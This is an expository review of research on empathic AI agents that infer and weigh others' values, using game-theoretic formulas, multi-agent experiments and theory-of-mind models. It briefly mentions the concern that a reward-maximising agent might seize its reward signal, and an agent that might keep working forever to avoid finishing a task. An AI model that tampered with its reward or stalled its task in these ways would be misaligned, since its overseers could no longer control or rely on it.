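If the robot had assumed that τ was 4, it would have attributed much of what it saw to chance, and the same two choices would have led it to give liquorice a probability of only 42%. Watching more choices helps, but it can't settle the matter completely, because doubling both τ and every utility leaves all the probabilities the same. An observer that allowed for people who reliably choose what they like least could even explain the visitor's behaviour by a love of chocolate. Inferring values from choices therefore requires an assumption about how rational the chooser is, which can't be derived from the choices alone. The observer also has to separate values from false beliefs, since a person who walks to an empty cupboard may be wrong about where the liquorice is.

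Different motives can also produce the same choice. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point to experiments in which a person divides a fixed sum with someone else. Suppose the person has 7 points, the other has 3, and the person hands over 1. They may care about the other's gain, or they may dislike being so far ahead. Offering them the chance to throw away 2 of their own points could separate the two motives, because someone who only dislikes the gap might accept, while someone who only cares about the other's gain has no reason to.

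Sometimes no choice can separate them. Suppose one person puts a weight of 1 on their own points, none on the other's, and loses 0.3 in utility for each point they are ahead (and gains 0.3 for each point they are behind). Their utility is

own − 0.3 × (own − other) = 0.7 × own + 0.3 × other

This is exactly the utility of someone who ignores the gap and weights their own points by 0.7 and the other's by 0.3. Stanley and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate terms for being ahead and being behind.

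### An early agent that adopted another's values

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) built a small agent that estimated another agent's values and then acted on them. They feared that a very capable agent trained to maximise a reward signal would seize control of the signal, and they wanted one that would adopt people's values instead.

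In the test world, two agents acted at the same time, and the next state depended on both actions. The second agent learned by trial and error to maximise its own reward. The first agent's task was to maximise the sum of both rewards, although it received only its own and did not observe the second agent's states or actions. It repeated the same action whenever it reached a particular state, counted how often that state recurred, and compared the counts for different actions. The second agent should steer towards situations that give it high reward, so a state should recur more often if the first agent's repeated action there benefits the second. The first agent used these frequencies as estimates of the second agent's values and added them to its own reward.

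The second agent earned least when the first agent pursued only its own reward. It earned almost as much when the first agent used the estimates as when the first agent received the second's true rewards, and in both cases the first agent gave up some of its own reward. However, Potapov and Rodionov showed only typical results from very simple worlds, and the method has obvious drawbacks. The first agent has to repeat a harmful action for a while to find out that it harms the second agent. Some actions also lead back to the same state sooner than others, regardless of what the second agent wants.

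The first agent would also need evidence that there was another agent to serve. Potapov and Rodionov compared the lengths of two descriptions of the first agent's history, one with a second agent and one without. The description with a second agent was longer at first because it included that agent's rewards, but it became the shorter of the two as the history grew. Potapov and Rodionov left open what should count as an agent, and wondered whether an empathic machine might adopt the values of the universe.

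### How people judge each other's values

Stanley and colleagues' *Utility Bayesian Model* uses Bayesian inference to describe how people judge one another's motives. It isn't a design for an artificial agent, and it gives the observer no particular reason to help anyone. But the observer does estimate another person's empathic concern, and an artificial agent could use such an estimate to decide whom to value.

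The observer starts with a bell-shaped distribution over each parameter of the other person's utility function, including the weights that person puts on their own payoff and on someone else's, and their dislike of being behind or ahead. After each observed choice, combinations of values that made the choice likely become more probable, and the rest become less so. The model therefore moves towards a position on a continuous scale and never has to label anyone as "generous" or "selfish".

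The test used repeated dictator games. In each round, a chooser picks one of two fixed allocations, such as 4 points for the chooser and 1 for the other player, or 3 for the chooser and 5 for the other player. The other player cannot change the outcome, so the chooser has no reason within the round to bargain or fear retaliation.

In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled choosers and predicted what they would do next. One valued both players' points equally, one valued only its own, one wanted to gain points and have the other player lose them, and one wanted to lose points itself. A single choice often revealed little. For example, three of the four would take an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 more.

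Stanley and colleagues scored each model by how badly it predicted participants' answers, so lower scores are better. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that did not learn from observations, 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice, and 13,272 for random guessing.

They then compared it with more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few discrete types. Each model used three to six points on a 5 × 5 grid of the two weights, on one's own payoff and on the other's, as the only possible types. They tried every set of three or four points and a random sample of the larger sets. The best of these models scored about 8,500. A model that started with the four true types in the right proportions scored 17,381, much worse than guessing, presumably because the participants could not have known at the start which four types they would meet.

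The comparison is fairly convincing, though not entirely fair. The researchers fitted the discrete models to the group as a whole and refitted only the best one to each person, which improved its fit slightly, to about 8,470. Another discrete model might have improved more if refitted this way, but it would have needed a large improvement to change the result. The test also covered only two parameters, in a setting with many clear observations. Stanley and colleagues accept that people may rely on simple types when they have less evidence.

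In the second experiment, 73 students played each other in groups of four to eight, with payoffs that were random whole numbers from 1 to 5. The students sometimes chose and sometimes predicted, so the researchers could compare how they chose with what they expected of others before seeing them choose.

| Average parameter | In people's own choices | In their first expectations of others |
|---|---|---|
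| Weight on own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Weight on the other's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

People correctly expected others to care mostly about themselves, but they underestimated others' self-interest and overestimated their general generosity. They also expected others to mind being behind but not being ahead, when the choosers' behaviour showed the opposite.

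People's expectations of others did not correlate significantly with their own preferences. This counts somewhat against the view, which Mohamed and colleagues cite, that people assume others share their tastes. But the study had 73 participants and rather noisy estimates for each, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation.

Stanley and colleagues also report that people valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 people's individual ratios, after the researchers excluded anyone with a negative weight on either payoff. The same 30 people put an average of 75.5% of their combined weight on their own payoff, or about three to one. A few people with extreme ratios probably account for most of the difference between the two figures.

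### Reward, preference and welfare

An agent that has worked out what another agent values still has to decide what to do on its behalf. Suppose a student is revising at midnight before an exam. She would most enjoy watching a series, and sleep would do her the most good, but she chooses to keep revising. A household robot could start the series, make coffee or dim the lights. If pleasure is the nearest human counterpart to reward, starting the series would give her the most reward. Making coffee would serve her preference (what she is trying to do), and dimming the lights would serve her welfare (what is good for her).

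Suppose a student is staying up late to revise, and a robot can either make her coffee or dim the lights to encourage her to sleep. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning makes the coffee, because it learns what she values from her choices. The "reward" it infers is whatever explains those choices, even if she hates every minute of revising. To dim the lights, the robot would need a view about what is good for her that does not come from her choices, and it would be overruling her based on that view.

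Even in a simple game, people may not prefer the options that give them the most reward. In Stanley and colleagues' second experiment, about one in nine choosers had a negative estimated weight on their own points. A helper that maximised those people's points would work against their choices.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* proposes a measure of well-being that an artificial agent could infer. It defines an agent's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the agent's own model of the world assigns to its experiences. That model also contains the agent's preferences, so the agent is well when things go as it expects and prefers. The measure therefore does not separate what an agent wants from what is good for it. A student who expects and prefers to revise all night would score well for doing so. The proposal is purely conceptual, and no experiment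 has yet shown how it would handle such a case.

### Keeping the other's options open

A helper that doesn't know another agent's goal may do better if it doesn't try to infer it. Du and colleagues (2020) built a helper that instead tried to increase a person's control over the situation. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that in some cases this helper did better than helpers that inferred the person's goal and worked towards it.

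In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the "leader", as much choice as possible. Like the agent that judged help by randomly generated rewards, their method is based on the idea that being able to reach many future states is useful for most goals. They did not use inverse reinforcement learning because it needs demonstrations of the leader acting well, and the leader's best actions depend on what the helper does.

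They measured choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* counts the states that the leader could reach within n steps. *Entropic choice* measures how varied the leader's state will be after n steps, taking into account how likely each state is. *Immediate choice* measures how evenly the leader's policy spreads its probability over the actions available at the next step. A leader that takes each of four exits equally often has 2 bits of immediate choice, and locking two of the exits cuts this to 1 bit.

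Immediate choice takes little compute, but it can be low either because a leader strongly prefers one option or because it is trapped. A leader that heads for one exit 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an immediate choice of only 0.24 bits, even though every exit is open.

In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Only helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In a second grid, the apple lay in a dead end and the leader needed no help, but some helpers with short horizons blocked the way in. The leader would have had few moves inside the dead end, so blocking it preserved its choice of moves but kept it from the apple. Helpers stayed out of the way if they had a long horizon and gave enough weight to later steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried Du and colleagues' method in the same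 two grids at three horizons, and no horizon worked in both.

In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice was about as useful as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The leader was caught less often when the helpers maximised its choice than when they shared its reward. The researchers think this is because the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught it.

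These two results rely on more information than the method is supposed to need. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so the helpers did not have to estimate it by watching. The leader had also finished learning and could not respond to being helped.

The method suits a helper that has no information about what someone wants. In the student's case, it would tend to leave the coffee, the lights and the screen within her reach. But it cannot use the evidence that she has been revising for three hours.

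### Protecting the other's future returns

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let the helper use whatever it believes about others' goals. In their basic version, one agent completes its task and other agents then act in the world that it leaves behind. The first agent has a set of candidate value functions V, each with a probability P(V). They may belong to different agents or be different guesses about the same agent. The first agent's reward is α₁ · r₁ on ordinary steps, where r₁ is the original reward for its task. On the step that ends the task, in state s′, it becomes

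α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′) (summing over the candidates V)

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1, α₂ serves as the weight w in the general form.

The household robot could use its beliefs about its visitor's preferences to decide what to leave her. Suppose a box of the sweets she prefers, liquorice or chocolate, is worth 2 to her, a box of the other is worth 0, and a mixed box is worth 1.5 either way. If the robot is 97% confident that she prefers liquorice, the liquorice box has an expected value of about 1.9, so the robot leaves that. If it had assumed that she chooses more randomly, it would be only 42% confident. The liquorice box would then have an expected value of 0.84 and the chocolate box 1.16, so the mixed box would be best. The considerate choice therefore depends on how rational the robot assumes she is.

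The first of two variants replaces the average with the worst case among all candidates that have any probability. The robot would then leave the mixed box however sure it was about the liquorice. This protects against rare disasters, but it also means that a very far-fetched hypothesis can rule out an action, because Bayesian updating with a softmax likelihood never reduces a candidate's probability to zero. The second variant gives no credit for raising a value above its starting level, so the agent has a reason to avoid harm but none to improve anything.

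Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents will play with in turn. An agent using the average left the doll close to most of the others. An agent using the worst case placed it to shorten the longest walk any of the others would need to reach it. An agent using the no-harm rule left the doll where it started, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

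In another experiment, two agents worked at the same time, so the first agent's reward included the second's at every step. To make a box, each had to collect materials and use the only key to a factory. The second agent followed a fixed routine, and the first learned with different values of α₂.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
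| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent had almost no concern for the second, it left with the key and the second could not finish. Putting the key back lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so a concern weight just over 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first to the second and left the total unchanged. In another version, the second agent arrived after the first had left. A high weight then led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory, even though the second would have lost no more points by fetching them than the first did.

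In both versions, however, the first agent had the second's real value function or reward function. The results show how an agent behaves once it knows what another values, but not whether it can infer those values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tried to solve where a realistic set of candidates would come from, and warn that an agent with the wrong candidates could do harm while calculating that it was doing good. Rewards on different scales are also a problem, because an agent whose rewards are numerically larger will dominate the sum.

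The basic version can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task. The term for other agents' expected returns is added only at the end, so if those returns are negative, the agent can avoid the penalty by carrying on. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if every step gives the agent a negative reward, later rewards count in full, and finishing is always possible. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that gets a positive reward at each step, which might keep working forever to avoid the penalty.

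## How much another's outcome counts

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns it 6 points but blocks an aisle, leaving another robot with 2. The long route earns it 4 points and leaves the other robot with 5. Even if the delivery robot knows all four numbers, it must still decide how much the other robot's points count. A self-interested robot takes the short route. An empathic robot may take either, depending on how much it cares about the other robot and on the formula that combines the two outcomes.

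### Formulas for combining outcomes

| Rule | Utility | The robot takes the long route if |
|---|---|---|
| Added weight | own + w × other | w is above 2/3 |
| Share | (1 − λ) × own + λ × other | λ is above 0.4 |
| Social value orientation | cos φ × own + sin φ × other | φ is above about 34° |
| Inequity aversion | own − α × (points behind) − β × (points ahead) | 4β is above 2 + α |
| Altruism and fairness | ((1 − λ) × own^ρ + λ × other^ρ)^(1/ρ) | it depends on both λ and ρ |

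The added weight, the share and the angle are three ways to express the same preference. The long route loses the robot 2 points and gains the other robot 3, so the robot chooses it if the other's points count for more than two-thirds as much as its own. Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses concern for others as an angle. An angle of 0° is pure self-interest, 45° counts both outcomes equally, and 90° counts only the other's.

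Small changes in a formula can alter what its numbers mean. Mohamed and colleagues add the social value orientation term to the agent's own reward, so the agent's reward counts twice. At full strength, an angle of 45° gives the other's outcome only 0.41 of the weight of the agent's own, and the delivery robot takes the long route only above 67°. "Full altruism" can also mean different things. An agent with λ = 1 ignores its own outcome completely, but *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (2019) describes a rule that mixes an agent's own outcome with the total for the whole group. Because that total includes the agent, a full altruist under this rule counts everyone equally.

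Inequity aversion is a different kind of preference because it depends on the gap between the two robots' points. On the short route the delivery robot is 4 points ahead, and on the long route it is 1 point behind. With a weight of β = 0.7 on being ahead and α = 0.4 on being behind, the short route scores 6 − 2.8 = 3.2 and the long route 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so the robot takes the long route. But a larger benefit to the other robot can make the delivery robot less willing to help. If the long route left the other robot with 9 points instead of 5, the delivery robot would be 5 behind, the long route would score only 2, and the delivery robot would take the short route.

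### Altruism and fairness together

The last formula in the table, from Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), avoids this reversal. Their conference paper, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, appeared online in July 2026. They use α for the weight on the agent's own outcome, written here as 1 − λ. The exponent ρ sets how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. (Wei and colleagues say the formula ignores inequality at ρ = 0, but it actually does so at ρ = 1.) As ρ falls, the smaller outcome counts for more, until it is the only one that matters.

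With λ = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the short route scores 4.8 and the long route 4.3, so the robot takes the short one. Changing ρ to −1 lowers the scores to 3.75 and 4.26, so the robot takes the long route instead. As long as all outcomes are positive, a gain for either robot raises the score.

The formula can't be applied directly to losses, because a negative number raised to a fractional power is generally not a real number. Wei and colleagues therefore apply it separately to the sizes of gains and losses and subtract the second result from the first. This reverses the fairness preference for losses. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, a loss of 3 for each agent scores −3, while a loss of 6 for one agent and nothing for the other scores −1.5, so the agent would prefer one of them to bear the whole loss. The reversal probably mattered little in their experiments, since the agents soon learned not to fire the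 beam that causes large losses.

The outcomes in the formula are returns, the discounted rewards each agent goes on to collect. The return of an agent that has just cleaned the river therefore includes the reward for apples it will eat later, which the running totals of Hughes and colleagues do not include.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, their version of Commons Harvest. In a harder version of Clean Up, each attempt to clean failed half the time. The table gives averages over ten runs. Equality is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one takes everything.

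| Learner | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The agents trained on the average of both rewards earned a much lower total than the agents with a fairness preference. Their objective cannot be the cause, because maximising the average also maximises the total. The agents trained on the average settled early into a division of labour, with one cleaning and the other eating, and never found the better arrangement in which both cleaned. Fairness seems to have helped here by steering learning away from that division of labour.

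In Harvest, the new preference produced 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the average reward, 0.49 for self-interest and 0.43 for inequity aversion. This evidence is weaker because every method used the same single random seed.

Wei and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and ρ and chose λ = 0.7 in both games, which puts more weight on the partner than on oneself. Raising λ in Clean Up led to more cleaning, but when agents were almost completely altruistic, both the apples and the work were divided very unequally. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 spread the cleaning more evenly and kept the total about the same. In Harvest with five agents, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no clear difference. Self-interested agents there already earned nearly equal amounts while they stripped the patches, so a preference for equality could change little.

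### The threshold for cooperation

How much concern an agent needs before it cooperates has an exact answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. The expected points are:

| | Agent's own points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3p | 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p |
| Agent defects | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p | 1 − p |

Cooperating loses the agent 1 + p points and gains the partner 4 − p. An agent with share λ therefore does better by cooperating when

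λ(4 − p) > (1 − λ)(1 + p)

which simplifies to 5λ > p + 1. Albarracin and colleagues build the same expression, 5λ − p − 1, into the model that each of their agents has of its partner.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, an agent with λ below 0.2 defects whatever it expects, and two such agents get 1 point each. An agent with λ above 0.4 cooperates whatever it expects, and two such agents get 3 points each.

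When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. If it is unsure what the other will do, it cooperates when p, the probability that the other cooperates, is below 5λ − 1. With λ = 0.3, that threshold is one half. Two agents with λ = 0.3 are playing Chicken, in which each would rather the other gave way. In one stable outcome, one agent cooperates and gets nothing while the other defects and gets 5. In another, each cooperates half the time, so both cooperate in a quarter of rounds and they average 2.25 points each.

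Inequity aversion has the opposite effect. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives both agents 3 points, while defecting scores 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating scores −5α and defecting scores 1, so the agent always defects. With α = 0 and β = 0.6, it cooperates if p is above one half, which is when the agent with λ = 0.3 defects. An inequity-averse agent protects itself against defectors, but two of them can get stuck in mutual defection if each expects the other to defect.

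An agent with a fixed share has no such protection, so a partner can exploit it over repeated play, as the next section describes.

### Thresholds in larger groups

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this threshold to measure how hard a game is. A game's *self-interest level* is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 0.6. The paper treats the rest of the reward as a binding transfer between self-interested agents rather than as altruism. Agents calculate their choices the same way in both cases, but a transfer also changes what each agent ends up with.

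The share of its own reward that a player keeps can be misleading in large groups. Suppose each player can pay 1 point into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone. With 4 players, contributing is worthwhile if each keeps less than 50% of its reward. With 100 players, each has to keep less than 2%, which sounds like near-total selflessness. But the rest is spread over 99 others, so the weight a player must give each other player's reward, relative to its own, only rises from 0.33 to 0.49.

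Early learning experiments tested whether concern for others helped, rather than how much of it agents needed. Peysakhovich and Lerer added others' rewards to learners' own, which made the learners more likely to settle on the better outcome in the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner also cooperates. In the 2018 experiments of Hughes and colleagues, agents shared the cleaning in Clean Up because they disliked being ahead of others. In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind had a reason to punish those that took too much. In 2020, McKee and colleagues trained groups with different social value orientations and found some evidence that mixed groups divided their rewards more equally than uniform ones.

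Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, then estimated thresholds for learned behaviour in groups of seven. They trained agents to be selfish, then lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept in steps, looking for the largest share at which the group did about as well as its best result. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward rose from 295 to 540 when the share fell from 0.33 to 0.29. In Clean Up, the threshold lay between 0.29 and 0.25. If an agent's own reward has a weight of 1, these ranges correspond to a weight on each other agent's reward of 0.33 to 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 in Clean Up.

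These are rough estimates from five runs per game, and they depend on what the agents have already learned. Agents that had learned to play alone but had never played with others also learned to cooperate at slightly higher levels of self-interest, though more slowly. Sharing more than the threshold required did not raise the totals. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, but received a share of everyone else's. If the others' rewards had only counted toward its utility, instead of being shared with it, it would have finished with nothing, like the poorest of the benevolent agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained.

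### When concern is complete

Two agents with λ = 1 cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so complete altruism works well there. It can fail when agents have to coordinate. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, describe two agents, A and B, who are choosing a concert. Leaving out one of their three concerts, the utilities are:

| | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
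| Both go to Bach | 6 | 1.1 |
| Both go to Mozart | 3 | 4 |
| They go to different concerts | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A and B are complete altruists and each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either concert. A wants the best for B, whose expected utility is 2.5 if A goes to Mozart and 1.05 if A goes to Bach, so A goes to Mozart. B goes to Bach because A's expected utility is 3.5 if B goes there and 2 if B goes to Mozart. Each ends up alone at the other's favourite concert, with a utility of 1. Two self-interested agents would also miss each other, with A at Bach and B at Mozart.

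In another of Kampik and colleagues' examples, two vehicles approach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. If each driver aims at its own favourite outcome, both drive and crash, but if each aims at the other's, both wait forever.

Counting both outcomes equally solves the concert problem because both agents then rank the options the same way. Bach has a total of 7.1 and Mozart 7, so both go to Bach. If the totals were tied, even agents with identical aims could end up at different concerts. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) makes this point about "Kantian" agents, which choose the action they would want everyone to choose. If two actions are equally good and the agents cannot communicate, they may choose differently and both get the worst outcome.

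Concern for others can also do harm when only some agents have it. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) studies large populations that mix altruists with self-interested agents. Its "perversity index" divides total welfare with the altruists present by what total welfare would have been if everyone were selfish. The altruists' effect depends on the type of game, so a designer cannot assume that adding a few altruistic agents to a road network, for example, will improve traffic.

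### No common scale

The choice of Bach over Mozart depends on adding A's utilities to B's. Suppose B's designer had made all of B's utilities ten times larger. B would behave the same way, because it would still rank the outcomes in the same order and accept the same gambles. But the totals would be 17 for Bach and 43 for Mozart, so two agents with equal concern would go to Mozart. Multiplying the other robot's points by ten likewise lowers, from 2/3 to 1/15, the weight at which the delivery robot takes the long route.

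In expected utility theory, a utility function describes a person's preferences among gambles. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that this function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it describes. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) quotes Luce and Raiffa's 1957 statement that two people's units are difficult to compare because there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure.

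Economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense at all. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Kenneth Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that they have "no meaning", with John Harsanyi, who defended them in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

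U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) notes that comparisons between people enter through the weights, which the theorem does not supply. If B's utility is multiplied by ten and B's weight is divided by ten, the sum stays the same. An empathic agent's w is ambiguous in the same way, because a weight of 0.5 has no meaning without a fixed unit for the other's outcome.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), some researchers cite the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Even if that is right, the system's designers still have to choose the weights.

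*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that choice data cannot justify equal weights because they do not show how strong people's preferences are. The previous section described one form of this problem, in which an observer that doubles both every utility and the assumed randomness predicts the same behaviour. A related objection to Harsanyi is that he had no good reason to use expected utilities to measure how well off people are. Expected utilities come from preferences among gambles, and a person who avoids risk does not necessarily gain less from good outcomes.

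Simulated games avoid the problem of comparing one agent's gains with another's because the researcher sets a common scale, usually by making an apple worth the same to every agent. Self-reference, in which an agent judges others' outcomes by its own values, also produces a common scale, but only by assuming that others feel their gains as strongly as the agent would.

### Ways of setting a scale

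One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then add them, which economists call *relative utilitarianism*. In the concert example, Bach then scores about 1.03 and Mozart 1.4, so both agents go to Mozart. Multiplying B's utilities by ten no longer affects the choice, but adding an option can. If another concert were available, worth 31 to B and 1 to A, B's preference for Mozart over Bach would shrink to a tenth of its size, and Bach would beat Mozart. The method also gives a person with mild preferences as much influence as a person whose life is at stake.

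Multiplying the agents' utilities together is another way to remove the effect of scale. Kampik and colleagues do this in their examples, mainly to discourage unequal outcomes. Bach scores 6.6 and Mozart 12, and multiplying B's utilities by ten would multiply both scores by ten, leaving Mozart ahead. However, the ranking still depends on where the zero point is set. Adding 10 to each of B's utilities, which also leaves B's behaviour unchanged, would put Bach ahead, with 66.6 to Mozart's 42.

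Caradonna and Raines look for a common unit of utility that can be described without referring to anyone's preferences. They call people's utilities comparable if some change to the world, such as giving everyone an extra unit of a good, raises each person's utility by the same amount wherever they start. That change serves as the common unit, and it need not involve a physical good. For preferences among gambles, they show that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the product of utilities all meet this definition and differ only in their unit. The product meets it because it ranks options in the same way as a sum of logarithms. If people's preferences are varied enough, every comparable sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

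This considerably narrows the choice of units, but several may remain, and they can rank the options differently. Caradonna and Raines accept that selecting one requires further economic or ethical judgement. They do not claim that their units measure what people actually feel.

An agent may not need a full common scale to compare utilities. *Welfarist Control Design* cites work by Amartya Sen showing that limited comparisons, such as "this person is worse off than that one" or "this person gains more", allow more ways of reaching a joint decision. A delivery robot with w = 0.5 only has to judge whether the other robot's gain is more than twice its own loss. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* avoids utilities altogether by combining people's choices, which requires no common scale but does not give stronger preferences more weight.

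Kampik and colleagues give their agents a shared value system. Each agent maps actions to consequences, such as "I wait 10 seconds", in its own way, but a single public table turns consequences into utility. Two agents get different utilities only if the consequences for them differ. In the bottleneck example, not waiting is worth 1, and every 10 units of waiting subtracts 0.1. Vehicle A needs 20 units of time to pass and vehicle B needs 10. If A waits, the utilities are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If B waits, they are 1 for A and 0.8 for B. The product of the two utilities is higher when A waits, so the slower vehicle gives way.

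They also give each agent an *acceptability function*, which labels every combination of actions as acceptable or not. In the bottleneck example, both vehicles driving and both vehicles waiting are unacceptable. The basic agent does what is best for itself as long as everyone finds the result acceptable, and otherwise maximises the combined utility over the acceptable options. These functions limit how much an agent must give up, since most societies would not expect people to accept a large loss whenever it helped someone else. The basic version still fails when both agents prefer acceptable but incompatible outcomes, so the two vehicles crash and the concertgoers miss each other. An improved version checks what happens if the other agent reasons the same way, and sends both concertgoers to the Mozart concert.

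The shared table works well for waiting times, which everyone can measure. For the concerts, where utilities come from personal taste and company, Kampik and colleagues write the numbers in directly instead of using a table. But agents most need help comparing utilities that depend on taste, because two people who hear the same music may get very different amounts of pleasure from it. The agents in their model also all follow the same rules and have complete information about the situation and each other's utilities. An agent that meets a stranger would have to estimate the stranger's utilities and find out whether the stranger accepts the table.

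## Theory of mind: predicting another agent and caring about it

An agent can know what another agent wants and still help badly if it gets the other's beliefs wrong. Suppose a visitor puts some liquorice in the left cupboard and leaves the room. Someone then moves it to the right cupboard and locks both cupboards. The visitor comes back and tugs at the left door. A household robot with the key will open the empty left cupboard if it simply helps with what she is doing, but it will open the right cupboard if it has worked out that she wants the liquorice.

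The second robot needs theory of mind because her action means different things depending on what she believes. Suppose the robot is initially 90% sure that she wants the liquorice, with a 10% chance that she wants the left cupboard itself, perhaps to store something. If she missed the move, she would tug at the left door with probability 0.95 in either case, so the robot's confidence stays at 90% when she does. If she saw the move, she would still tug at the left door with probability 0.95 if she wanted the cupboard, but if she wanted the liquorice she would do so only by mistake, say with probability 0.05. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.045 for the liquorice and 0.095 for the cupboard, so the robot's confidence that she wants the liquorice falls to 32%, and it should open the left door.

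Developmental psychologists have run nearly the same experiment on infants, as described in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures* (Buttelmann, 2017). An adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and an assistant moved it to the other while the adult either watched or was out of the room. The adult then tried to open the first box, now empty and locked, and the child, who knew how the lock worked, could help. According to *Actions do not speak louder than words*, 18-month-olds more often opened the box with the toy when the adult had missed the move, and more often went to the empty box when he had seen it. Later studies have only partly replicated the result, and the task may measure whether infants understand goals rather than whether they track beliefs.

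Whatever infants do, the case shows that a helper must use the visitor's beliefs to interpret and predict her actions, and its own beliefs to work out what would actually benefit her.

### Learning to predict by watching

The models described earlier infer people's values from their choices by assuming that people choose roughly sensibly. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption and trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict other agents' actions from their past behaviour alone.

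ToMnet has three parts. A *character network* turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to summarise what the agent is generally like. A *mental-state network* summarises the current episode so far in a similar way. A *prediction network* combines both summaries with the present scene to estimate the probability of each next action and predict which objects the agent will consume and where it will spend its time. ToMnet is trained on many different agents, so it learns what they have in common and can adjust quickly to a new one.

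Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents in small grid worlds with walls and coloured objects, then tested it on 120 others. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred from past episodes which kind of agent it was observing and which object that agent preferred. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, depending on whether they explored by following the wall on their left or on their right.

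A false-belief test used agents that could see only a 5 × 5 area around themselves. An agent saw its favourite object, but had to walk to another square before coming back for it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. A swap in view made the agent much less likely to turn back towards the old location, while a swap out of view did not change its behaviour. ToMnet's input included the whole grid and the swap, yet it still predicted that an agent that had missed the swap would go to the wrong place. It did so even when its training had included no swaps. It captured the limits of the agents' sight less exactly, and tended to predict that distant changes would affect them somewhat.

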